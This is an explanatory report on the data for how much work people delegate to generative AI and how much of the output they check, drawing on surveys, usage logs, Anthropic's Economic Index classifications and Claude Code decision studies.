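# How Much Work Is Delegated to AI and How Much of It Is Checked: The Existing Data

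## What it means to delegate work to AI and to check it

Generative AI systems produce text, computer code and other material from written instructions. People use them at work through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and increasingly through agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things like edit files or run programs over many steps. Someone who has AI draft a letter or repair a program delegates part of the labour and usually some of the decisions. That person may then check the result line by line, glance at it, or send it on unread. The amount of work people delegate is therefore a separate quantity from the amount of the result that anyone checks. Researchers, AI companies and employers have measured both, but their methods differ too much to combine the figures into one rate.

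### Adoption, use and delegation

Adoption is the loosest concept behind these figures. A person or an organisation adopts AI by using it at all, however little work it does. Use for a given task is narrower. An accountant may use AI to write emails every day but never to prepare a tax return. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, built a survey around this difference. They identified each worker's occupation, showed the worker its ten most important tasks, and asked which of these the worker performs and which ones AI regularly helps with. The answers still don't show how much the AI did, because a worker who wanted a synonym and a worker who had the whole report written can tick the same box.

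Delegating to AI means giving it a piece of work to carry out, and the extent of delegation is how much the AI does and decides without further human input. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf. Because agents work from loose instructions in ordinary language, users also let them decide much of how the task gets done. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish strict execution of a narrow specification from open-ended delegation, where an agent may break up an objective and pursue sub-goals of its own. "Translate this paragraph" is close to strict execution, while "find out why customers abandon the sign-up page and fix it" is close to open-ended delegation. They also say that delegation assigns responsibility, which may well be right, but there is little data on responsibility,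 and the available figures mostly concern how much work AI does and how much it decides.

People who delegate a whole task to AI may or may not check the result. A manager can have AI write an entire report and then verify every number in it, or write one with AI sentence by sentence without opening a single source. Some existing measures don't separate delegation from checking. When Anthropic asked its employees how much of their work they could "fully delegate", its write-up contrasted active supervision with handing off tasks that need no verification. A low answer could therefore mean that people delegate little, or that they delegate a lot and check it.

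### Where checking can occur

Checking is any act by which a person finds out whether AI output is correct or fit for use. With agents, it can begin before the agent acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. In its plan mode, the agent writes a plan and normally makes no edits until the user approves. At this stage the person is reviewing what the agent intends to do, and a sensible plan can still produce a wrong result. Users can also choose auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time. This postpones the check if they review the changes afterwards.

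Chatbot users can first check the AI's work during the conversation, by disputing a claim or asking for the reasoning. They can then check the finished output, for example by comparing a summary with the contract it summarizes, running a program, or looking up a citation. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) uses "verification" to mean checking output before acting on it, which is sensible but leaves out anything discovered afterward.

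Checking counts as review if it is done by someone other than the person who delegated the work to the AI, or if a company's rules require it. Software teams have a well-developed form of review. On GitHub, a site where many of them keep their code, a change arrives as a pull request, a proposal that others can comment on before someone merges (accepts) it. The person who asks Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, for a pull request may approve the result, but if the project requires approvals, GitHub does not count that one and someone else must approve it.

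The last point at which work can be checked is after use, for example when an auditor draws a sample or a customer complains. Whether that is too late depends on whether the action can be undone, which Tomašev and colleagues call reversibility. A drafted email, for example, can wait for inspection until it is sent. Some decisions must by law be checked earlier. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data-protection regulator on automated decisions about people, requires human involvement before an organisation applies the decision, while the outcome can still change.

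Downstream checking is any checking that happens after the output has left the AI product, where the provider cannot see it. It includes a user looking up a figure in a ledger, a colleague reviewing a memo containing the figure, and an auditor reading that memo a year later. It does not include a user questioning the figure in the chat, because that happens inside the product.

### Whether, how deeply, and with what result

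"I checked it" can mean that someone skimmed the text for odd phrasing, ran a test, or redid the calculation from the original figures. *Alignment Debt* (2025) offers one way to separate whether people check from how thoroughly they check. Its survey classifies respondents as verifiers if they cross-check AI output with any external source, then counts how many distinct sources each one uses. The count is a rough measure of thoroughness, since reading the original contract carefully is a more thorough check than looking quickly at four websites.

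Checks also differ in what they examine. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), drawing on earlier work with data analysts, distinguishes checks of the procedure (what did the tool do?) from checks of the result (does it make sense?). A wrong formula can produce a plausible total, and then only a check of the procedure would expose the error.

The ICO sets a stricter standard. Human involvement must be active, "not just a token gesture", and the reviewer needs training, the relevant data and the authority to change the outcome. Ad hoc spot-checks don't meet the standard because they leave some decisions unchecked. The standard applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and would be excessive for a task like sending a meeting invitation. A ticked approval box may not show whether the reviewer was actively involved or had the necessary training,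 data and authority.

It is harder to establish whether the check caught the errors. The catch rate is the number of errors found divided by the number present. Suppose a reviewer reads a hundred summaries and corrects six errors. The catch rate is 100% if the summaries contained six errors, but only 20% if they contained thirty. Ordinary work records show only how many errors were found. To learn how many were present, someone has to redo the work independently or plant known errors beforehand.

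### Three kinds of data

A usage log is an AI provider's record of conversations, requests and actions in its own product. In principle, it shows what the user asked for, how much the AI produced, and whether the user came back with an objection. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests also tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions, which may both be signs of checking. Agents can generate much more detailed logs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code can export events such as prompts, commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests to a customer's own monitoring system. For each decision to accept or reject an action, the export also records the source, such as a person's choice at a prompt or "config", which mostly means that the settings determined the decision and nobody was asked. The export doesn't show whether the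 person read an edit before accepting it.

Logs record only what happens inside the product. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) notes that its conversation data would miss checks such as running code, testing an app elsewhere, showing a draft to a colleague, or fact-checking in one's head. Logs also exclude people who do not use AI and usually do not record the user's occupation, as Bick and colleagues point out.

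Self-reports can cover all of this, but they depend on memory, on wording and on who answers. The US Census Bureau used to ask companies about AI in "producing goods or services" and in late 2025 widened the question to any business function. The new wording by itself raised the reported rate, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds that some respondents do not know what their colleagues do with AI, and that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using it. Answers to questions about checking probably have a similar bias, since few professionals want to admit that they passed something on without reading it.

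Records of the work itself include code repositories, document histories, court filings and audit files. People create them for reasons other than research, and they preserve approvals, corrections and dates. They often don't show whether AI did the work. An approval in these records, like an accepted edit in a log, proves that somebody clicked but not that they checked the work.

### Two pieces of work, from request to use

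Suppose a company lawyer uploads a forty-page supply contract to a chatbot and asks for a one-page summary. She asks where the liability cap comes from, and the AI cites clause 14. She pastes the summary into a memo, opens the contract, reads clause 14 and the termination clause, and corrects the notice period from thirty days to sixty. A senior colleague reads the memo and approves it by email. Months later, during a dispute, the company discovers that the summary left out an automatic renewal.

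Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, running in Manual mode, to fix a rounding bug in an invoicing program. The agent makes twelve file edits. She approves the first and picks the option that allows edits for the rest of the session, so the other eleven go ahead without a prompt. The agent runs the project's tests, which pass. She reads the combined change and opens a pull request, a colleague comments and approves it, and the team merges it. Two weeks later, a customer reports a new bug and the team reverts the change.

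| Step | Usage log | Self-report | Record of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contract summary** | | | |
| Request and AI's answer | Yes | From memory | Only if the company requires a note of AI use |
| Question about the liability cap | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Lawyer reads clauses, corrects the notice period | No | Yes, if asked | The correction, in the document's history; not the reading |
| Colleague approves | No | If researchers ask the colleague | The email |
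| Omission comes to light | No | Perhaps | The dispute file |
| **Code change** | | | |
| Request and twelve edits | Yes | From memory | The resulting change |
| One edit approved by hand, eleven by setting | Yes, with the source of each decision | Roughly | No |
| Tests pass | The run and its outcome | Yes, if asked | If the project stores test results |
| Developer reads the change | No | Yes, if asked | No |
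| Colleague comments and approves | No | If researchers ask the colleague | Yes |
| Fault and reversal | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The log includes the lawyer's question about the liability cap, which led to no change, but not her most useful check, which changed thirty days to sixty.

### Every percentage needs a denominator

The share of the developer's work that a person checked depends on whether we count edits or pull requests. She approved one in twelve edits in advance, and a second person reviewed the only pull request. Both figures are correct, but readers can't interpret either one without knowing what it is a percentage of.

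Adoption rates have the same problem, because they vary with what is counted. If one company has 910 employees, nine others have ten each, and the only AI users are 300 people at the large company, then 10 per cent of companies have adopted AI, 30 per cent of workers use it, and 91 per cent of workers are at a company that has adopted it. Allen traces much of the disagreement between American surveys to such differences, and treats the share of workers at adopting companies as an upper bound on the share with access to AI tools.

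A task's share of conversations can be a misleading measure of how much people use AI for it. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as C = ω × a × n, where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the proportion of that work for which people use AI, and n is the number of chats that one instance of the task takes. If two tasks are equally common and people use AI equally often for both, but one takes six chats and the other takes one, the first will appear six times as often in a log. The definition of a chat also varies, from a single user message in the OpenAI data they examined to a whole conversation in the Anthropic data.

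The share of work that is checked can also differ depending on whether work is measured in hours or outputs. If someone has AI write nine half-page emails and a forty-page report, and checks only the report, they have checked one of the ten outputs but about 90% of the pages.

### Hard cases

A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. A developer who reads that the tests passed has checked the code, but only for what the tests cover. This check is weaker if the agent also wrote the tests, since the same misunderstanding of the task can end up in both the code and the tests. If a server runs the tests and nobody looks at the results, no person has checked anything. An automated check may sometimes be better than a human reading the code, and Tomašev and colleagues argue that tasks such as formal code verification can be delegated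 with hardly any trust. This is a good reason to count automated controls, but separately from human checking, because a combined measure would give the same score to a team that reads every change and a team that reads none.

A second AI that reviews the first raises the same issue, and the stakes are higher because some products now let it replace the human reviewer. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which the AI makes permission decisions for the user. This mode is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. Anthropic's documentation says that a second model "reviews actions instead of you", but warns against treating it as a replacement for review on sensitive operations. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that administrators can let the AI's approval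 count toward the number a project requires, though the setting is off by default. Neither counts as checking in the sense used here until a person reads what the second AI found and makes a decision. The second AI may well catch more than a tired colleague would, but anyone who counts approvals in a repository now has to find out whether people or AI gave them.

Papers differ on whether asking a chatbot about its own answer, for example by typing "are you sure?", counts as checking it. *Verification Without Distrust* includes asking the system to explain itself among the quick checks that a chat makes possible, while *The Decision to Verify* (2026) treats going back to the same chatbot to check its own information as a form of overreliance. Much depends on the reply. A plain "yes" gives the user nothing independent to go on. If the reply cites clause 14 of a contract, she has something to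 look up, but the check takes place only when she opens the contract and reads the clause. The chat log contains her question whether or not she does this.

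## How much work is done with AI

Calculating the share of AI's work that people check requires knowing how much work AI does. Researchers have measured how many companies and workers use AI, how many hours people spend with it, which of an occupation's tasks appear in usage logs, which tasks people say AI could do, and what share of finished output AI produced. In 2026, the American figures ranged from 6% of working hours spent with AI to 55% of workers using it.

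### Companies and workers that use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Each round goes to 200,000 businesses from a rotating pool of 1.2 million, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share had reached 24.6% by the round that ended on 4 October. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, Willison calculates an average of 40.7% over the six latest rounds. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of businesses with at least ten workers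 used AI in 2025.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the rate of AI use among businesses in the winter of 2025–26 rises from 18% to 32% when businesses are weighted by their number of employees. The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives estimates that 78% of the labour force works at companies that have adopted AI. Company size can't explain the gap between 32% and 78%, which TechInformed reports, because both figures already allow for it. That leaves the other causes Allen gives, such as the wording of the questions and how substantial the use has to be to count.

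A company can count as using AI even if it uses it very little. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives. In the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of companies actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Surveys of workers look just as inconsistent at first. The Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick, Blandin and Deming run online every quarter, covers about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, of whom about 3,500 are employed. Respondents come from a commercial panel and receive a small payment, so they may be more comfortable with technology than most people. The researchers weight the answers to match official labour statistics, and they report that the rate of ChatGPT use in their survey is close to the rate in another survey that recruited people by random address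 and included some without internet access. The polling company Gallup surveyed a much larger sample, 23,717 employees in February 2026, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Its main figure includes anyone who uses AI in their job at least a few times a year.

The third source, the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), reports a household survey about 11 job tasks. Its definition of AI is the broadest and includes voice recognition and machine learning. The table also includes the newest Gallup figures, from Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and two series from the Real-Time Population Survey. One series is from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026). The other is from *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the blog of FRED, the St.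 Louis Fed's data service.

| What counts as use | Period | Share of US workers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% | Census Bureau |
| AI in one's role | Second quarter 2026 | 52% | Kemp |
| "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Second quarter 2026 | 45.2% | Bick and colleagues |
| Generative AI for work in the last week | Second quarter 2026 | 39.2% | FRED Blog |
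| AI a few times a week or more | Second quarter 2026 | 30% | Kemp |
| AI daily | Second quarter 2026 | 15% | Kemp |

The surveys' estimates differ much less when they cover the same period. Of the 55% of workers who used AI in the Census Bureau's survey, 30% had not used it at work in the last week. That leaves about 38.5% of all workers, very close to the 39.2% in the Real-Time Population Survey. The Census Bureau also found that 24% of its AI users had used it every day that week. They make up 13% of all workers, the same as Gallup's figure for daily use in February. The match is partly luck, because the surveys define AI differently. Still, a reasonable estimate is that in spring 2026 about four in ten American workers used AI for their jobs in a given week, and about one in seven used it daily.

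Workers who use AI use it for only some of their tasks. In the task-level data from Bick and colleagues, two out of five tasks have an adoption rate above 20% among the workers who perform them, but no task exceeds 70%. According to their summary, 40% of occupations have an adoption rate of at least 50%, compared with less than 3% of tasks. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) asked 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common kinds of office work and found higher rates, from 25% among people who maintain records to 57% among those who design software or computer systems.

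### Hours spent with AI

Generative AI assisted 6.3% of American working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1% in 2024, according to the FRED Blog. If the people who used it in a given week worked about as long as everyone else, it assisted 16% of their working hours, or about six and a half hours in a forty-hour week.

The figure is imprecise because it is calculated from ranges, not exact hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, explain that respondents say whether they used AI on one workday, several or all of them. Respondents then choose a range for the time they spent actively using it on those days: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four. Each combination of answers gives a minimum and a maximum, and the published series uses the midpoint. For example, someone who works eight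 hours a day for five days, uses AI every day and chooses "1 to 4 hours" could have used it for anywhere from 5 to 20 hours, or 13% to 50% of their working week. The calculation gives 12.5 hours, or 31%.

In computing and mathematical occupations, the share was 15.1%, more than double the national average. A year earlier it was 11.9%, and it fell to 9.7% before rising again. These occupations make up about 4% of American employment, so each round of the survey may include only about 150 of these workers, and some of the change is probably sampling noise.

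Another reason hours are a poor measure of the amount of work is that AI shortens the work it helps with. Respondents estimated that AI saved them time equal to 2.2% of working hours, so the work that took 6.3 of every 100 hours would have taken about 8.5 of 102 hours without it. By that measure, the AI-assisted share of work is closer to 8% than to 6%. This adjustment relies on people's guesses about how long the work would have taken, which could easily be wrong in either direction.

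It is also unclear what respondents count as "actively using" AI. A developer who starts an agent and goes to a meeting may count the minute it took to start the agent or the hour it ran. An analyst who spends an afternoon checking a report that AI wrote in thirty seconds may not count the afternoon.

### Tasks that AI does and tasks that it could do

Economists define an occupation's exposure to AI as the share of its tasks that AI can do or already does. The June 2026 report in Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, compares four versions of this measure.

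Theoretical exposure is the share of tasks that a large language model could do in principle. Observed exposure, which Anthropic attributes to Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), is the share that Anthropic finds people already doing with Claude. Anthropic also asked Claude users about their own jobs. Reported exposure is the share of their tasks that these users believe AI could do entirely on its own today, and anticipated exposure is the share they expect it to be able to do in twelve months.

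Only observed exposure records work that AI has actually taken part in, but it counts kinds of tasks rather than how much work is done. Half of the tasks on an official list for accountants could appear in the logs even if most accountants never open Claude. A task's appearance in the logs also doesn't mean that Claude did it well. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic therefore calculated another version that gives less weight to tasks at which Claude often fails and more to those that matter most in the job. Claude proved proficient in large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects, among other occupations.

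The reported and anticipated figures come from the Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June. About 9,700 people remained after it dropped those with fewer than five sessions. Respondents chose one of five bands, from "almost none" to "nearly all", for the share of their tasks AI can do today and the share they expected it to be able to do next year. Anthropic converted each band to its midpoint. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for next year than for today, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People in occupations highly exposed to AI expected about the same increase as everyone else.

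The sample isn't representative of the American workforce. About 30% of respondents had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and another 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Only 12% were women. This mix probably raises reported exposure. Respondents who had Claude complete more tasks with little input also tended to think AI could do more of their work, and women in the sample delegated tasks this way less often than men in similar occupations. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of tasks AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year.

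Reported exposure is consistently higher than observed exposure. Anthropic suggests that this is partly because nobody does every task on their occupation's list. Suppose the list has ten tasks and four of them appear in Claude's logs, so observed exposure is 40%. If a worker does only five of the ten, including the four in the logs, she could accurately report 80%. Anthropic also suggests that the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than their colleagues do.

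The wording of the question probably also widens the gap. Anthropic asked respondents what AI could do, but concluded that they "use AI for more than we give it credit for". A manager who believes AI could write all her emails may still write them herself. Some respondents must also use other companies' products, which don't appear in Claude's logs.

Observed exposure has its own weakness, because Anthropic must assign each conversation to a task, usually without knowing the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues show this problem in similar data from OpenAI, where more than 15% of chats are classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tighten a brief is doing legal drafting, but the chat looks like editing. The same problem seems to occur across providers, as the ten largest tasks account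 for between 46% and 61% of use in the chat data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, compared with 22% in the survey, where workers pick tasks from their own occupation's list. Bick and colleagues name Massenkoff and McCrory among the researchers who have used such classifications to estimate exposure, and think the resulting estimates are likely to be inaccurate, which would mean that observed exposure is too high for editors and too low for lawyers.

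Theoretical exposure scores are an unreliable substitute for data on actual AI use. Bick and colleagues could explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption between occupations, depending on which published score they used. Clerical workers tend to use AI less than their scores predict, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills.

### The share of output that AI produced

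Anthropic now also sorts conversations by what they produce, and found that 20% of work conversations in its chat and Cowork products ended in a document or report. We can't use this figure to calculate what share of all workplace documents AI writes, because Claude's logs don't include the documents people write without Claude. To measure AI's share of output, researchers need a collection that includes work produced both with and without AI. Public code repositories include both, and much of the research on output has used them.

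Since repositories often don't show whether AI did the work, researchers have to infer it from the code. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a classifier to detect AI-written functions, the small named units from which programs are built. They took functions in the programming language Python that people had written before AI tools were common, had one language model describe each function in English, and had another write a new function from the description. The classifier could then learn differences in style from pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by AI. The researchers ran it on tens of millions of changes on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American contributors submitted at the end of 2024.

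Any such estimate depends on the classifier's error rates. If *p* is the true share of functions written by AI, *s* the proportion of those that the classifier flags, and *f* the proportion of human-written functions that it flags by mistake, then the flagged share is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If AI wrote 30% of the functions, a classifier with *s* = 90% and *f* = 5% would flag 30.5%, because the two errors nearly cancel. If AI wrote only 5%, the same classifier would flag 9.25%, almost double the true share. Researchers who know both error rates can solve for *p*, but the rates may change when newer models write in a different style or when people rewrite AI output. The 2024 estimate also covers only public code in one language. It predates most of the growth in coding agents, so the current share is almost certainly higher.

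Developers' estimates are higher too. In a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, developers said that 42% of the code they commit is AI-generated or AI-assisted. AI companies have given still larger numbers for their own staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that AI was writing about 90% of the code on most of the company's teams. Google had reported 50% in 2024 for its code-completion tool. It divided the characters that programmers accepted from AI by those characters plus the ones they typed by hand, and excluded pasted text. A programmer who accepts a long suggestion and then deletes most of it would raise Google's percentage without adding much AI code to the finished program, while a classifier would measure only what remained. Nobody can compare a company's figure with the others unless the company says whether it counts characters, lines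 or whole changes.

### One team, three percentages

In a hypothetical team of ten programmers who each work 40 hours a week, nine use AI during the week, so adoption is 90%. Five of them use it for 20 hours each and the other four for 5 hours each, which means the team uses AI for 120 of its 400 hours, or 30%. AI writes 6,000 of the 10,000 lines of code the team merges that week, or 60%. Its share of the lines is twice its share of the hours because AI writes quickly and the team spends much of its remaining time on meetings, planning and reading, which produce no code.

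The output figure is the easiest of the three to change. If 3,000 of AI's lines are sample data that somebody generated with one request, and the team leaves them out of the count, the work is the same but AI's share drops to 3,000 out of 7,000 lines, or 43%.

Now suppose the nine AI users switch to agents. Each spends one hour a week writing instructions, and the agents produce the same 6,000 lines while the programmers do other things. Adoption is still 90% and AI still produces 60% of the output, but the share of hours spent with AI falls from 30% to just over 2%. Time spent with AI can therefore fall because people are delegating more of the work to it.

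## Whether people hand over whole tasks or work through them with AI

Chat logs show part of how a person and an AI divide a task, which hours and lines of code don't measure. For example, two analysts may each have a ten-page report after an hour, though one gave the AI a single instruction and the other revised every paragraph with it. Since February 2025, Anthropic has used chat logs to estimate how often people have Claude complete a task with little further input, which it calls automation, and how often they work through the task with Claude, which it calls augmentation.

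### How Anthropic classifies conversations

Anthropic's researchers classify conversations with a system called Clio, in which Claude reads the conversations and the researchers see only totals and summaries (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets. Software counts some, such as the number of turns, and Claude works out others, such as the topic, under instructions to omit private information. Clio then groups conversations with similar topics, discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and has Claude write a title and summary for each remaining group. Finally, Claude reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

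To measure automation, Anthropic had Claude sort conversations into five fixed patterns. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions. Claude receives the transcript and the definitions of the patterns, writes two or three sentences of reasoning, and names the pattern that fits best. If a conversation contains several patterns, Claude picks the most frequent one. Anthropic encourages it to answer "None" liberally when the pattern is unclear.

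| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a complete task with minimal interaction | Asks Claude to reformat a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Has Claude do the task and mainly reports what happened | Pastes in each new error message from a script |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines Claude's output over several rounds | Asks for concrete metrics in a draft marketing strategy |
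| Learning | Augmentation | Wants an explanation more than a finished product | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has Claude check the user's own work | Asks whether the logic of a database query is right |

"Validation" means AI checking a person's work, not the reverse. In the first sample, it was the smallest of the five patterns, and nearly all of it concerned translations. None of the five patterns shows whether the user checked what Claude produced. If a user asks Claude where a figure came from, the conversation will probably count as learning or task iteration, or as directive if most of the other messages are plain requests.

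Handa and colleagues also had people check 150 of Claude's labels, and the checkers judged 90.7% to be the best choice. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 95%. The sample may also differ from ordinary conversations, because it included only those on which users had sent feedback, which Anthropic's privacy policy lets researchers read. Some errors wouldn't affect the automation share, such as confusing learning with task iteration, and others would cancel out. But if every error had been augmentation labeled as automation, the automation share would be about nine points too high, which is more than it has ever changed from one period to another.

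### Chat and API figures since January 2025

The table combines figures Anthropic published in September 2025 with those in its January 2026 report. The trade publication PPC Land puts augmentation in chat at 53% for February 2026. If about 3% of conversations fitted neither group, as in November, automation was about 44%.

| Period of the data | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Automation in the API |
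|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024–January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not measured |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | About 44% | 53% | Lower than in November |

The original paper by Handa and colleagues gave 43% and 57% for the first period. These figures add up to 100%, so they probably exclude the conversations that Claude labelled "None", which the later reports include in the total.

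August 2025 is the only month in the table in which automation was more common than augmentation in chat. Directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of the total, and they fell back to 32% by November. Anthropic suggested that better models needed fewer corrections or that users had grown more confident about delegating. It had also switched to a newer version of Claude to classify the conversations. When it ran the August data through the previous version, automation was 45% instead of 49%, so half of the eight-point rise since January depends on the choice of classifier. Anthropic changed the classifier again for November. The fall from 49% to 45% that autumn is no larger than the difference between the two classifiers on the August data, so it is not good evidence that people had started to delegate less.

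The mix of users and tasks changes as well. The chat figures cover all kinds of use, and only 46% of the November conversations were for work. New users also delegate more than established ones. According to figures in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), 38.1% of conversations were directive among people who had joined in the previous six months, compared with 29.4% among those who had joined earlier. If newcomers went from 40% to 60% of all conversations, the directive share would rise by 1.7 points even if nobody changed their habits.

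Much of the work people delegate most readily has moved from chat to the API, which also carries traffic from Claude Code. Anthropic's March 2026 report describes coding tasks moving from augmentation in chat to more automated work through the API. Since August 2025, the share of tasks from computing and mathematical occupations had fallen by 18% in chat and risen by 14% in the API. People could therefore be delegating much more to Claude overall even though the automation share in chat stayed flat.

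API and chat figures aren't directly comparable, because each API record contains a single request and response, and Anthropic has no data linking it to earlier ones. If a user revises a letter in five rounds through another company's app, the log contains five separate records, and each may look like a complete task with no discussion. Companies probably do automate more through the API, since software often sends the requests and no person is there to discuss the answer. But some of the gap between 45% and 75% must come from the missing context.

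The API figure for February 2026 is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that automation in the API "decreased sharply" while augmentation rose only slightly. If both descriptions are right, more records must have fitted neither group. Claude Code is a likely reason, because it had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic and it splits a job into many small requests. A single request to search a file for a word doesn't look much like either delegation or collaboration when it is seen on its own.

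The definitions may also have changed. In June 2026, Anthropic illustrated the feedback loop, which counts as automation, with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Under the 2025 definitions, that looks like task iteration, which counts as augmentation, because the user is refining a draft and not reporting an error from a program. The example may just be loosely chosen, but if the classifier followed it, many conversations would move from augmentation to automation. Between about two-fifths and half of Claude chats have been classified as automation since early 2025, and the data don't establish a trend.

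### How much Claude decides

A user can hand over a whole task, such as a short translation, and leave almost nothing to Claude's judgment. In January 2026, Anthropic therefore began publishing a separate measure of autonomy, in which Claude rates how much decision-making the user left to it, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme").

The two measures can rank groups in opposite orders. In November 2025, automation was much more common in the API than in chat, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. New and established chat users differed by almost nine points in how often they were directive, but their autonomy scores were nearly identical, at 3.42 and 3.40. The overall autonomy score for chat rose from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February, according to PPC Land.

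In June 2026, Anthropic compared autonomy across products and types of output. Calculations, translations and answers to questions scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations were among the highest because they require many choices. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, on 26 of 31 types of output, and by 0.37 points on average. The average would rise by that much if 37 of every 100 sessions scored one point higher and the rest stayed the same. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, so the averages are better for ranking products than for measuring how much more autonomous one is than another.

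About a third of the gap exists because people use Claude Code to make different things, and the rest because they give Claude more freedom when making the same kind of thing. Blog posts are the clearest case. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Anthropic describes the underlying requests as similar.

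The model explains some of the difference, since 54% of Claude Code sessions use Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of models, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. But among sessions that used the Sonnet class, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. The product probably encourages people to delegate more, because Claude Code can open files and run programs to get information that a chatbot would have to ask the user for. Its users may also have been more willing to delegate before they installed it.

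Users can be more involved in conversations where Claude also writes more. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

### Who makes the decisions in Claude Code

A single autonomy score can't show which decisions a user kept. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session and attributes each one to Claude or the user. It also sorts them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.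 Each session therefore gets two percentages, one for planning and one for execution.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). For example, a shop owner who wants to stop customers from ordering sold-out items might decide that the website should hide them, and leave Claude to find the relevant file and write the code.

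These averages alone don't give the overall share of decisions that people make, because that share also depends on how many planning and execution decisions a session contains. At the average rates, a user would make 15 of 50 decisions, or 30%, in a session with 10 planning and 40 execution decisions. With 20 of each, the user would make 18 of 40, or 45%. Counting decisions also ignores their importance. Choosing a variable's name and choosing how long to store customers' data could each count as one decision.

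The study also measured how much Claude did between messages. A typical session had about four turns. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, such as reading a file or running a command, and wrote about 2,400 words per turn. It took about eight actions per turn where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. Claude therefore took more actions when it made more of the decisions, although a doubling is modest for such different ways of working.

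People who know more about a task get more work out of each instruction. Anthropic had Claude rate users' apparent expertise on a five-point scale, partly from how precisely they gave directions and who corrected whom. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of work experts do. After Anthropic controlled for factors such as the type and estimated value of the task, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions. That compounds to about 41% more actions over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140% more before the controls.

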